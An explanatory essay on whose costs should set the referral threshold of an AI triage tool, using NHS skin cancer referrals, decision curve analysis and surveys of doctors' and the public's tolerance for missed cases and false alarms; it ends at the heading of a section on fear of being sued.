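# Whose costs should set the referral threshold of an AI triage tool?

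## What does an AI triage tool decide when it refers a patient?

An AI triage tool is software that uses patient data, such as a photograph or a list of symptoms, to sort patients by urgency or decide who gets further assessment. This is a narrower task than diagnosis. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes triage in general practice as choosing between self-care, a routine review, an urgent appointment and an emergency referral, without establishing what the patient has.

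The tool can miss a case by failing to refer someone who has the condition (a "false negative"), or raise a false alarm by referring someone who does not have it (a "false positive"). How many of each error it makes depends partly on how good the tool is and partly on the threshold somebody chooses for it. Skin cancer referrals in England are a good example because the National Health Service (NHS) publishes the steps in some detail and software already makes some of the decisions.

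### One referral, step by step

GPs, or family doctors, can use a referral threshold without AI. Suppose a woman shows her GP a mole. The GP can score it on a checklist that appears in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions selected for referral* (2023), a planning document from NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and tests. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour earn two points each. A diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation earn one point each. If the mole scores three or more, the GP refers her urgently for suspected skin cancer. A mole that has grown and now measures 8 mm scores three, so the GP refers her. If it has grown but measures only 5 mm, it scores two, and the GP would not refer her on the checklist alone, but could still do so for other reasons, such as the mole looking like melanoma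 under magnification.

Under NHS England's *Implementing a timed skin cancer diagnostic pathway* (2022), the target is for a patient on the urgent pathway to hear within 28 days whether she has cancer. Traditionally, a dermatologist examined every patient in person. In many areas, photographs are now taken first and a dermatologist reads them remotely. In some hospitals, software reads them before any dermatologist does.

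Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Dermatology Imaging Clinic* (2026), a leaflet for patients, describes a clinic that uses an AI triage tool named DERM. Staff ask the patient about her medical history and get her consent. They then spend about 20 minutes photographing the mole with a smartphone and a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that shows detail below the surface of the skin. DERM analyses the images. If the result is "not cancer", the clinic discharges her to her GP and phones or writes to her. Otherwise the dermatology team normally sees her the same day and may take a skin sample or remove the mole, which can keep her in the department for up to four hours.

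The word "refer" covers two decisions here. The GP has already referred the patient to the clinic, and the tool then decides whether to refer her on to a dermatologist. The rest of the discussion is about the tool's decision.

An AI triage tool usually converts the photograph into a number before making that decision. Moleanalyzer pro, another skin tool that NICE considered, gives each mole a score from 0 to 1. Its maker, FotoFinder Systems, treats scores up to 0.2 as inconspicuous, scores from 0.21 to 0.49 as needing further clarification, and scores of 0.5 or more as conspicuous. Other tools show the user only a label such as "benign", but the software still needs a rule for assigning labels to images. The threshold is the score or probability at or above which the tool refers the patient. The tool can use the photograph to assess how suspicious a mole looks, but not to determine how suspicious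 it must look to justify referral. For that reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that developers should choose thresholds on medical rather than statistical grounds.

A triage tool's score is not always a probability. Moleanalyzer's score measures how closely a mole resembles stored images of malignant tumours, so 0.3 need not mean a 30% chance of cancer. Where a tool does give probabilities, calibration is how well they match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk, about ten of them will have cancer. If the aim is to refer every patient with at least a 5% chance of cancer, but the tool regularly shows 3% when the true risk is 6%, patients who were meant to be referred will go home. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model can rank patients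 well by risk and still be badly calibrated.

### Why fewer false alarms mean more missed cases

Most people on the urgent pathway do not have cancer. NICE's *Committee discussion*, part of its guidance on DERM, reports that only 6% of urgent referrals prove to be skin cancer. The other 94% are "non-urgent or non-cancer cases", though some of these people have conditions, such as psoriasis, that need treatment. In more recent figures, from NHS England's *FDS Activity and Performance by End Reason and Suspected Tumour, November 2025* (2026), 3,469 people with suspected skin cancer learned that they had cancer and 58,070 learned that they did not, so the share with cancer was a little under 6%.

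Prevalence is the share of a group who have the condition, so it depends on what one counts as the condition. O'Neill, Sharma and Shahidullah (2024), in *Do suspected cancer pathway referrals to dermatology meet the NICE criteria*, give the 6% as the share with melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, the two common skin cancers that can spread. Basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, grows slowly and rarely spreads, and its treatment falls outside the NHS waiting-time rules for cancer. A tool that sends home a patient with a basal cell carcinoma has missed a case only if someone has decided that basal cell carcinomas count.

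At 6% prevalence, 60 of 1,000 people on the urgent pathway have cancer and 940 do not. A tool's sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it refers, and its specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not refer. The table shows two imaginary tools, each at a low and a high threshold. Apart from the 6%, the figures are invented.

| Tool and threshold | Cancers referred (of 60) | Missed cases | False alarms (of 940) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
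|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool, low threshold | 57 | 3 | 564 | 95% | 40% |
| First tool, high threshold | 54 | 6 | 282 | 90% | 70% |
| Better tool, low threshold | 59 | 1 | 376 | 98% | 60% |
| Better tool, high threshold | 57 | 3 | 141 | 95% | 85% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of sensitivity and specificity that a given threshold produces. The first two rows show the same software at different thresholds. Raising the threshold spares 282 people an unnecessary appointment but sends three more people with cancer home without a referral.

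Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cancers because the scores of people with and without cancer overlap. Some harmless moles look like melanomas and some melanomas look harmless, so both groups include people with the same middling scores. When someone raises the threshold, the tool stops referring everybody whose score lies between the old setting and the new one. Most of these people have harmless moles, but a few have cancer, and the tool can't refer only those few because its score doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Referring all 1,000 people would miss no cancers but raise 940 false alarms, while referring nobody would raise no false alarms but miss all 60 cancers.

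The same thing happens with tests that don't use AI. England's bowel cancer screening programme looks for blood in a stool sample. In January 2026, the UK National Screening Committee announced in *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* that the programme was lowering the level of blood that triggers further tests from 120 micrograms per gram to 80. The test has not changed. As a result of the lower threshold, NHS England (2026) expects to catch more cancers early and to offer 35% more screening colonoscopies a year, many of which will rule cancer out.

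A better tool raises far fewer false alarms for the same number of cancers found, because its scores for the two groups overlap less. In the table, it finds 57 cancers with 141 false alarms, where the first tool raised 564. But somebody still has to choose between its two rows by deciding whether finding two more cancers is worth 235 more false alarms. Only a tool that scored every cancer above every harmless mole would remove that choice. Accuracy can't settle it, so it requires a judgement about how bad each error is. That judgement is usually expressed as a cost ratio, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed case.

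### Three jobs, and what a miss means in each

The harm from a missed case depends on what happens next to the person the tool did not refer, and this varies a good deal with how people use the tool.

In the Bradford clinic the tool sorts patients whose GPs were already worried enough to refer them. According to NICE's planning document, a patient whom the tool clears gets advice to watch the mole and go back to the GP if it changes, and the GP may then refer her again. Some hospitals add a second read, in which a dermatologist checks the images that the software has labelled benign before anyone goes home. Without one, a missed cancer goes untreated until the patient notices a change and gets through the pathway again. That delay may mean a larger operation for a basal cell carcinoma, and it can be fatal for a melanoma, which is very treatable when doctors find it early but often deadly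 once it has spread. The delay may be shorter for some patients. The lay members of NICE's committee expected that some people would not trust a verdict from AI alone and would go straight back to their GP. That would also use up some of the appointments the tool was supposed to save.

A tool can also work one step earlier and decide whether to refer at all. NICE's planning document describes one proposal, in which a GP's receptionist or an online form sends the patient directly to have photographs taken. A suspected melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma leads to an urgent referral, and a suspected basal cell carcinoma or pre-cancer to a routine referral, a community clinic or a GP's review. If the mole looks benign, the service discharges the patient, possibly without any doctor having looked at the mole. A patient referred routinely is at least in a queue, but Skin Analytics, the company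 that makes DERM, told NICE's committee that people may wait up to 12 months for a dermatologist. Cancer is probably also less prevalent among these patients, because no GP has yet filtered out the obviously harmless moles. Lower prevalence means more false alarms for every cancer found, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The remaining job is advising the public where to seek care. Alamoudi and colleagues use the term "symptom checkers" for tools that give this advice directly to patients, often without a clinician overseeing it. General-purpose chatbots now give such advice too. Here the "unreferred" patient is someone at home who has read that the problem can wait. Nobody has taken a photograph or booked a follow-up, and often no clinician knows that the person asked. The condition may also be one that kills within hours. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin,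 Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, where even advice to see a doctor within a day or two is a missed case. However, a person who doubts the advice can still go to the emergency department, whereas a patient can't overrule a hospital's decision not to give her a dermatology appointment.

The consequences of a false alarm also depend on the tool's job. In the skin clinic, a false alarm means an anxious wait and perhaps a small scar for the patient, and it takes a dermatologist's time away from someone else on the list. A false alarm from a symptom checker may send a healthy person to sit in an emergency department overnight. A threshold that suits one of these jobs may therefore be quite wrong for another, even if the software is the same.

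### Who could choose the threshold

At least six parties could set it:

- The manufacturer, which can fix the threshold before it sells the tool. Skin Analytics' *DERM Patient Information Leaflet* (2026) tells patients that DERM aims to find as many skin cancers as possible and that some people will therefore go for checks on harmless moles.
- A public health programme, which can set one threshold for a whole country, as the English bowel screening programme does.
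- The hospital or clinic that runs the service and has to find staff for every referral.
- An insurer, where one pays for the appointments and the treatment.
- The clinician who uses the tool and has to face the patient afterwards.
- The patient, who either has the cancer or loses the afternoon.

There is no reason to expect the parties to agree on a threshold. Yamin and colleagues, writing about emergency care, say that a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public payer "may reasonably prefer different trade-offs". Van Calster and colleagues note that the weight of each error can vary with the patient's preferences, the healthcare system and the individual clinician. The parties cannot avoid the choice by ignoring it, because a tool that refers some people and not others applies a threshold whether or not anyone has thought about it. Wynants,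 van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, observe that people often define risk thresholds ad hoc, with unstated assumptions about the cost of each error.

An AI triage tool in a clinic can apply only one referral threshold to a given patient, but several parties bear the costs of its mistakes. Whose costs should set the threshold?

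## How does a threshold put a price on a false alarm?

Choosing a threshold is the same as choosing a cost ratio, which is how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Someone who thinks one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms should refer every patient with at least a 10% chance of having the condition, and anyone who sets the threshold at 10% is acting as if they thought so. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used the same arithmetic in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* to work out how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should order a test, and how likely before the doctor should treat without testing.

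### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose a patient with a mole has a probability p of having cancer. If the tool refers her and she has cancer, she gains, because a doctor finds it sooner. Call the size of that gain B, for benefit. If the tool refers her and she doesn't have cancer, she loses an afternoon, some sleep and perhaps a piece of skin. Call that loss H, for harm. The gain has probability p and the loss has probability 1 − p, so referral is worthwhile on average when

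p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, start from this inequality. At the threshold the two sides are equal, and referring her is neither better nor worse than sending her home. Solving for p gives

threshold = H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the units don't matter. If B is nine times H, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Conversely, a threshold of t implies that one missed case is as bad as (1 − t) / t false alarms.

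| Threshold | False alarms as bad as one missed case |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 3% | about 32 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |

England's guideline for urgent cancer referrals uses a risk threshold of 3%, which puts it in the second row. Small changes to the threshold affect the ratio most when the threshold is low. Moving it from 3% to 1% triples the ratio, while moving it from 50% to 48% hardly changes it.

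A 10% threshold is the lowest cancer risk at which the tool refers a patient, so more than one in ten of the patients it refers should have cancer.

Wynants and colleagues estimate B and H for ADNEX, a model that predicts the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, which they put at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a treated cancer, 5 for unnecessary surgery on a harmless tumour and 0 for a harmless tumour left alone. Finding and treating a cancer lowers the harm from 95 to 15, so B is 80, and H is 5 because unnecessary surgery raises the harm from 0 to 5. Missing a cancer is therefore as bad as 16 unnecessary operations, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

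B depends on what treatment can achieve. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug is worth taking only if a person's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

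The threshold also depends on whose harms are counted. The ADNEX example counts only harms to the patient. If a hospital also counted the surgeon's lost time and judged it as bad as the complications, H would double to 10 and the threshold would rise to 11%, even though the model and the patients were the same.

### Adding up a whole clinic

To judge a tool across many patients, one counts the cancers it finds and subtracts the false alarms, after converting the false alarms into their worth in cancers. The result is its net benefit:

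net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients, a true positive is a patient with cancer whom the tool refers, and a false positive is a false alarm. The last term, t / (1 − t), is the odds at the threshold and equals H/B. At a threshold of 10% it is one ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one cancer found. Each missed case means one fewer true positive, so the formula has no separate term for missed cases.

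*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares calculating net benefit to doing the accounts of an importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars. She has to convert one currency into the other to know whether she made a profit. A net benefit of 0.05 is worth as much as finding five cancers per 100 patients with no false alarms.

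Here is an invented example. GPs refer 10,000 patients to a skin clinic and 600 of them have cancer. The clinic can run its triage tool at either of two operating points:

- Setting A has 98% sensitivity and 50% specificity. It finds 588 cancers, misses 12 and raises 4,700 false alarms.
- Setting B has 94% sensitivity and 75% specificity. It finds 564 cancers, misses 36 and raises 2,350 false alarms.

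Moving from A to B avoids 2,350 false alarms and misses 24 more cancers, which is about 98 false alarms avoided for each extra missed cancer. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost ratio. The next table gives the net benefit per 10,000 patients for three parties with different thresholds. (Dividing by 10,000 gives the figure in the formula.)

| Option | Party with a 0.5% threshold (199 to 1) | Party with a 3% threshold (about 32 to 1) | Party with a 10% threshold (9 to 1) |
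|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 553 | 309 | −444 |
| Setting A | **564** | 443 | 66 |
| Setting B | 552 | **491** | **303** |
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 3% threshold, each false alarm counts as about 1/32 of a cancer found. Setting A's 4,700 false alarms therefore offset 145 of the 588 cancers it finds, leaving a net 443. At the same ratio, setting B's false alarms offset only 73.

The party with the 0.5% threshold prefers A and the other two prefer B, though all three are considering the same software and the same patients. A refers 2,374 people whom B does not, and 24 of them, or 1%, have cancer. A party that wants to refer people at 1% risk will therefore choose A, and a party that doesn't will choose B. The preference changes at a ratio of about 98, or a threshold of about 1%. Parties with more extreme ratios would not want the tool at all, because above roughly 390 it is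 better to refer everyone and below about 4 it is better to refer nobody.

### How to read a decision curve

The table covers three thresholds, while a decision curve shows the net benefit at every threshold in a range. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis*, using models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, two nearby glands. They wanted something simpler than a full decision analysis, which needs a value for every possible outcome. They assumed that the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment reveals how that patient weighs the two errors. The net benefit calculation is much older, and Rousson and Zumbrunn trace it to Peirce, who called it the "utility of the method".

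The plot has the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. Referring nobody is a flat line at zero. Referring everyone is a line that starts at the prevalence and slopes down. *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts* (Millard and Flach, 2025) explains why this line always reaches zero where the threshold equals the prevalence, which is 6% in the example. At that point the harm from false alarms exactly cancels out the benefit of referring the cancers. The tool is worth using at any threshold where its own curve is above both lines. If the plot shows several tools, the best one for a party is the one with the highest curve at that party's threshold.

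For a tool that gives probabilities, the threshold on this plot determines both which patients count as referred and how much weight each false alarm gets. Settings A and B are simpler because the referrals stay fixed and only the weight changes.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simpler check. A tool is better than referring nobody if the share of people with cancer among those it refers is above the threshold, and better than referring everyone if the share among those it sends home is below the threshold. Under setting B, 19% of the patients referred and 0.51% of those sent home have cancer, so B is better than both policies at any threshold between 0.51% and 19%. At 0.5%, B is slightly worse than referring everyone, which is why referring everyone is one point ahead in the table.

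It is a mistake to compare a curve's height at one threshold with its height at another. Setting A scores 564 at a threshold of 0.5% and 443 at 3%, although it refers the same people. Only the weight given to each false alarm has changed. Millard and Flach warn that differences in net benefit are not comparable from one threshold to another. One therefore can't use the curve to choose a threshold, and Vickers and colleagues, in their 2019 guide, call the belief that one can "a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". One has to decide which thresholds are reasonable before looking at the curve.

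*Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) describes software that looks for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. The paper reports that net benefit was highest at a threshold of around 0.5, and mistakenly infers that the software is most useful at this default threshold. A threshold of 0.5 treats a missed metastasis as exactly as bad as a false alarm, and the paper's discussion of the net benefit curve gives no medical reason for weighing them equally.

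### Three myths about thresholds

Wynants and colleagues think three common beliefs about risk thresholds lead to bad decisions. One is that sorting patients into risk groups is more useful than reporting each patient's risk. A tool that replaces a probability with "high risk" or "low risk" treats everyone in a group alike and can separate two patients with nearly the same risk. A patient needs the probability itself, such as 30%, to apply her own threshold. Wynants and colleagues make an exception for emergencies, where nobody has time to deliberate and groups tied to a recommendation help people act. Triage tools often work under that kind of time pressure, but a hospital that receives only the word "benign" can't tell how close the patient was to a referral.

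The threshold is chosen separately from the model, and a model's sensitivity and specificity depend on that choice. In the ADNEX data, a threshold of 6% gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%, while a threshold of 50% gives 76% and 90%. Thresholds for the same disease also change over time. In 2013, American heart associations lowered the level of risk at which they recommended treatment to prevent cardiovascular disease, and a later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised it.

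A computer can find the threshold that maximises a given statistic, but that statistic has a cost ratio built in. The remaining myth, that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data, obscures cost ratios the most.

Accuracy, the share of patients whom a tool classifies correctly, is the simplest case. It counts every error equally, so its cost ratio is 1. In the invented clinic, setting A classifies about 53% of patients correctly and setting B about 76%. Referring nobody is more accurate than either, at about 94%, because 94% of patients don't have cancer. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object that accuracy also ignores differences between patients. A missed prostate cancer can kill, while a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and men weigh these harms differently.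 They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at the two that were not about health care.

If the tool's probabilities are right, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed case. Millard and Flach note that people often use this cut-off by default. It refers only patients who are more likely than not to have the condition, so it would send home someone with a 40% chance of melanoma. Few people would do that, and Wynants and colleagues say that reasonable thresholds for severe illness don't usually exceed 50%.

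The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it gives equal weight to the share of sick patients whom the tool gets right and the share of healthy ones. That makes it look fairer than accuracy, but Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising it implies a threshold equal to the prevalence. At the skin clinic's 6%, that makes one missed cancer as bad as about 16 false alarms. The ratio would be 99 in a clinic where 1% of patients have cancer, and about 1.4 among the women in the ADNEX data, 41% of whom had cancer. These differences come entirely from how common cancer is in each group, not from how much harm a missed cancer does. The index remains popular. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, a study of eye disease in people with type 2 diabetes, plots decision curves and then picks its threshold with the Youden index, "as is usual".

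These methods can give very different thresholds. In the ADNEX data, the threshold with the fewest errors was 31%, and the one based on estimated harms was 6%. The model would miss 12 of every 100 women with cancer at 31% and two at 6%, but the higher threshold would class 24 fewer of every 100 women without cancer as high risk. Wynants and colleagues add that fitting the threshold to another sample from the same population could give a different result.

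A minimum sensitivity, such as "the tool must find 95% of cancers", also sets how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found, though less obviously. Van Calster and colleagues say that such targets have no basis in decision analysis, because the thresholds needed to meet them vary with specificity and prevalence. A 95% target would force the invented clinic to use setting A and accept 98 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. If only 1% of patients had cancer and the two settings kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the clinic would still have to use A, but it would have to accept about 620 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

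### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula for the threshold assumes that the tool is well calibrated. If all of a tool's probabilities were divided by ten, a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would see 4% and might turn down a biopsy, as the 2019 guide points out. That decision would be wrong even though his threshold was sensible.

Smaller errors matter too. In a group of 894 women with ovarian tumours, Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more cancers than ADNEX had predicted. At a ratio of nine to one the formula gives a threshold of 10%, but the threshold that did the least total harm in this group was 6%, because the model's probabilities were too low. Hoessly explains that a tool that underestimates risks can be worse than referring everyone, because it sends home too many people with cancer, and that one that overestimates them can be worse than referring nobody.

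A clinic with good records can avoid this problem. The comparison of settings A and B used only counts of cancers and false alarms, so the same method would work for a tool whose score is not a probability. The clinic would try each possible cut-off on past patients, weight missed cancers and false alarms by its cost ratio, and keep the cut-off with the lowest total. It would need outcome records for the patients who went home as well as those who saw a doctor, and its past patients would have to resemble its future ones.

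### What one ratio leaves out

Even when a model is well calibrated, someone still has to decide whose B and H go into the formula. Rousson and Zumbrunn describe the ratio between them as typically subjective. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold has no link to real harms. The resulting figure still looks precise, which may make the problem harder to notice.

A single ratio also gives every missed case the same weight. The 24 extra cancers that setting B misses might be melanomas or slow-growing tumours, and the patients might return in a month or in two years. Net benefit is the same either way unless someone has built these differences into the ratio. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021) shows how one ratio can combine many outcomes. In its simple version, a prostate biopsy decision has four outcomes, with values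 of 1 for a healthy man left alone, 0.95 for an unnecessary biopsy, 0.8 for a cancer found and 0.35 for a cancer missed. The gain from finding a cancer is 0.45 and the harm of an unnecessary biopsy is 0.05, so the ratio is nine and the threshold 10%. A fuller version would have 12 outcomes, because it would separate minor from major complications and low-grade from high-grade cancers. The threshold could still be 10%, and nobody could tell from it how the analyst had valued any of the 12 outcomes.

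The ratio also doesn't show who bears the harm. Under setting B, 24 more people go home with an undetected cancer so that 2,350 others can avoid an appointment. Net benefit weighs the total of many people's small losses against the large losses of a few. At a ratio of 98, A and B have almost the same net benefit, but a patient with cancer, a patient without it and the dermatologist who has to see them would each prefer one setting to the other.

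Defenders of net benefit accept that the ratio is subjective, but argue that nobody has to know the right one because a decision curve can cover every ratio a reasonable person might hold. The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues quotes a urologist who would not do more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. He can imagine colleagues acting at a risk of 6% or 7% and some older patients waiting until 15%, but he thinks nobody should have a biopsy below 5% and few would refuse one above 20%. The paper therefore examines thresholds from 5% to 20%. In its hypothetical study, using a new blood marker is better than biopsying everyone only at thresholds above about 11%, so the marker would help some patients and not others. A statistical model does better than either across the whole range, so an anxious patient and a reluctant one could both use it even if they would choose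 different thresholds.

Recent studies use ranges in a similar way. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* interprets its results at thresholds between 5% and 30%, and notes that a single threshold would represent only one preference. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of heart patients, reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at five thresholds from 5% to 30%.

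This is a good way to decide whether to use a tool, but it is less help with setting a threshold, because somebody still has to choose the range. In the prostate example, a urologist chose it by imagining what his patients would want, and Vickers and colleagues say that patients need not be directly involved at that stage. The range can also be very wide. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries thought thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX. A 5% threshold corresponds to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer found, and a 40% threshold to 1.5.

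Even if the range of ratios is narrow, the clinic has to pick one threshold to use the tool. One tool may be the best choice at every ratio, but a single threshold rarely is. In the invented clinic, a party with a ratio of 50 and a party with a ratio of 150 could agree to buy the tool, but the first would run it at setting B and the second at setting A.

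## How differently do patients, clinicians, hospitals and insurers weigh the two errors?

The cost ratio depends on whose harms one counts, because a missed case and a false alarm affect each party differently. If a tool sends home a woman with melanoma, she may die of it, her GP may face a complaint, and her insurer may save money for a few months. If it refers a woman with a harmless mole, she loses an afternoon and the hospital may earn a fee. The table shows the main gains and losses.

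| Party | Missed case | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Gets treatment later, with worse health and possibly death as a result. Avoids a test for now. | Suffers anxiety, lost time and sometimes a needless biopsy. May feel reassured afterwards. |
| Referring clinician | Risks blame, regret and perhaps a lawsuit. Saves the work of referring. | Has more paperwork and perhaps a complaint from the hospital. Avoids the risk of blame for a miss. |
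| Hospital paid per visit | Loses the fee for the visit, but may earn more later from complex treatment. May face a lawsuit. | Earns a fee, if it has staff to spare. |
| Hospital on a fixed budget | Saves an appointment now, but may have to provide harder treatment later. May face a lawsuit. | Loses staff time, and other patients wait longer. |
| Insurer or public payer | Saves the cost of the visit. Pays more later if the disease gets worse, unless someone else covers the patient by then. | Pays for the visit and any tests. |

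A hospital can lose or make money on a false alarm, depending on how it is paid. Suppose that a skin appointment costs a hospital £100 to provide and that a hospital paid per visit receives £150 for it. In the invented clinic with two settings, moving from setting B to setting A adds 2,350 false alarms per 10,000 patients. The hospital paid per visit would make £117,500 from them, as long as it had the staff. A hospital on a fixed budget would use up £235,000 worth of appointments and receive nothing extra. A false alarm is also a greater burden on a hospital with a long queue.

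Researchers have mostly asked patients, the public and clinicians about these trade-offs, rather than hospitals or insurers. Buckell, Madyiwa and colleagues (2025) planned to survey health care payers and medical device makers for *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care*, but dropped the plan because they expected fewer than ten respondents. One therefore has to infer how hospitals and insurers weigh the two errors from how they are paid, or from the algorithms that some insurers use.

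### What Swedish doctors and the public want from AI

*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which questionnaires were mailed to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults in Sweden. About 225 physicians (45%) and about 155 members of the public (31%) replied. The questionnaire gave current human performance at triaging chest pain, triaging sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). For each task, respondents stated the most cases an AI should be allowed to miss and the most it should be allowed to refer unnecessarily.

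In the chest pain example, a nurse refers 84 of 100 patients with an emergency and 66 of 100 patients who don't need referral, so her sensitivity is 84% and her specificity 34%. Physicians wanted the AI to refer 95 of the 100 emergencies, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups wanted it to refer no more than 50 of the 100 other patients, a specificity of at least 50%. Results were similar for the other two tasks.

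The University of Gothenburg's news release on the survey, *AI must outperform physicians*, attributes the gap between 95% and 100% to different ways of weighing missed cases against unnecessary tests. That may be right, but we can't work out anyone's cost ratio from these answers. To do that, respondents would have to accept more of one error in return for less of the other, and here they could ask for less of both. A tool with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity makes fewer of both errors than the nurse, so people would prefer it whether they thought a missed emergency was as bad as two false alarms or 2,000.

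Suppose a developer can't meet the physicians' standard and must choose between two versions of a tool. The first refers 95% of emergencies and 80% of other patients, and the second refers 88% and 50%. If one in ten patients with chest pain has an emergency, then among 1,000 patients the first version finds seven more emergencies and raises 270 more false alarms, or about 39 for each additional emergency found. A physician who considers a missed emergency 20 times as bad as a false alarm would reject that trade, and one who considers it 60 times as bad would accept it, but both could have given the same answers to the questionnaire.

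The public's demand for 100% sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because the public wanted fewer false alarms than the nurse produces as well. Taken literally, the demand means that no number of false alarms is as bad as one missed emergency, so the AI should refer everybody. Rasmus Arvidsson, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Gothenburg's news release that a tool that called every patient sick would miss nobody but be useless.

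Other surveys are even less informative because they measure a single acceptable error rate, which lumps missed cases and false alarms together. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports that 44 staff in a Danish radiology department, polled in February 2022, would accept errors in 6.8% of an AI's reports on knee arthritis and 11.3% of a human's. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), 30% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed said that an AI's error rate must match that of the best dermatologist. These surveys show that people hold AI to a higher standard than human clinicians, but that finding doesn't help set a threshold.

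### Equal skill, different thresholds

Two doctors can be equally good at recognising cancer and still refer very different numbers of patients. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* (Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues, 2018) separates a GP's ability to tell who has cancer from the GP's inclination to refer. This inclination works like a tool's threshold, in that a GP with a lower threshold refers on weaker evidence.

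This inclination seems fairly stable. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, describe two earlier studies, about a year apart, in which 165 GPs judged hypothetical patients with different possible cancers. GPs who were inclined to refer in one study were also inclined to refer in the other, but skill in one did not predict skill in the other. They also cite evidence that differences in the thresholds of whole practices account for more missed cancers than differences in skill do.

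To find out the reasons for the inclination, Kostopoulou and colleagues recruited 200 GPs between December 2022 and April 2023. Each GP read descriptions of nine patients who might have bowel cancer, with risks from 1% to 40%, and said how likely they would be to refer each one. The GPs then saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk and could change their answers. Afterwards they rated the benefits and harms of referral for the patient, for the NHS or society, and for themselves or their practice.

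Among these ratings, the value a GP placed on benefits to patients best predicted referral. Benefits and harms to the NHS or society came next, and there was no clear sign that benefits or harms to the GP mattered. The algorithm made GPs slightly less likely to refer, but they left 75% of their referral decisions unchanged, and their values still affected those decisions. An AI tool that shows a probability therefore lets GPs largely apply their own threshold, whereas one that shows only "refer" or "don't refer" applies a threshold that someone else chose.

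Kostopoulou and colleagues also asked how many referrals of people without cancer would be acceptable for each cancer found. The median answer was 33 and the mean was 43, but 17% of the GPs said 90 or more, on a scale that stopped at 100. A patient's chance of referral can therefore depend on which GP they see.

The question was about all the referrals that lead to one cancer, so the answer of 33 is an average across patients with different risks. It shouldn't be read as the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed cancer, although it is close to the 32 implied by the 3% threshold in England's guideline. Most patients referred at that threshold have a risk above 3%, so there should be fewer than 32 false alarms per cancer overall. On the urgent skin pathway there are about 16. A GP who would accept 33 across the whole pathway may therefore be willing to refer some people whose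 risk is well below 3%.

*The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (2018) reports how Dutch GPs weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. Asked what risk they would accept of missing a heart attack or a similar emergency in a patient without typical symptoms, 71% chose a maximum between 0.1% and 1%. A maximum of 1% implies a cost ratio of 99, meaning that a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. When asked how many unnecessary referrals they would accept for each emergency found, 26% said 10 to 25, the most common answer, while 21% said 5 to 10 and 19% said 25 to 50. The two sets of answers are compatible if most of the patients they refer have a risk well above 1%. A developer who mistook 10 to 25 for the cost ratio would set the threshold between about 4% and 9%, and the tool would send home patients whom most of these GPs would want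 to refer.

### Fear of being sued

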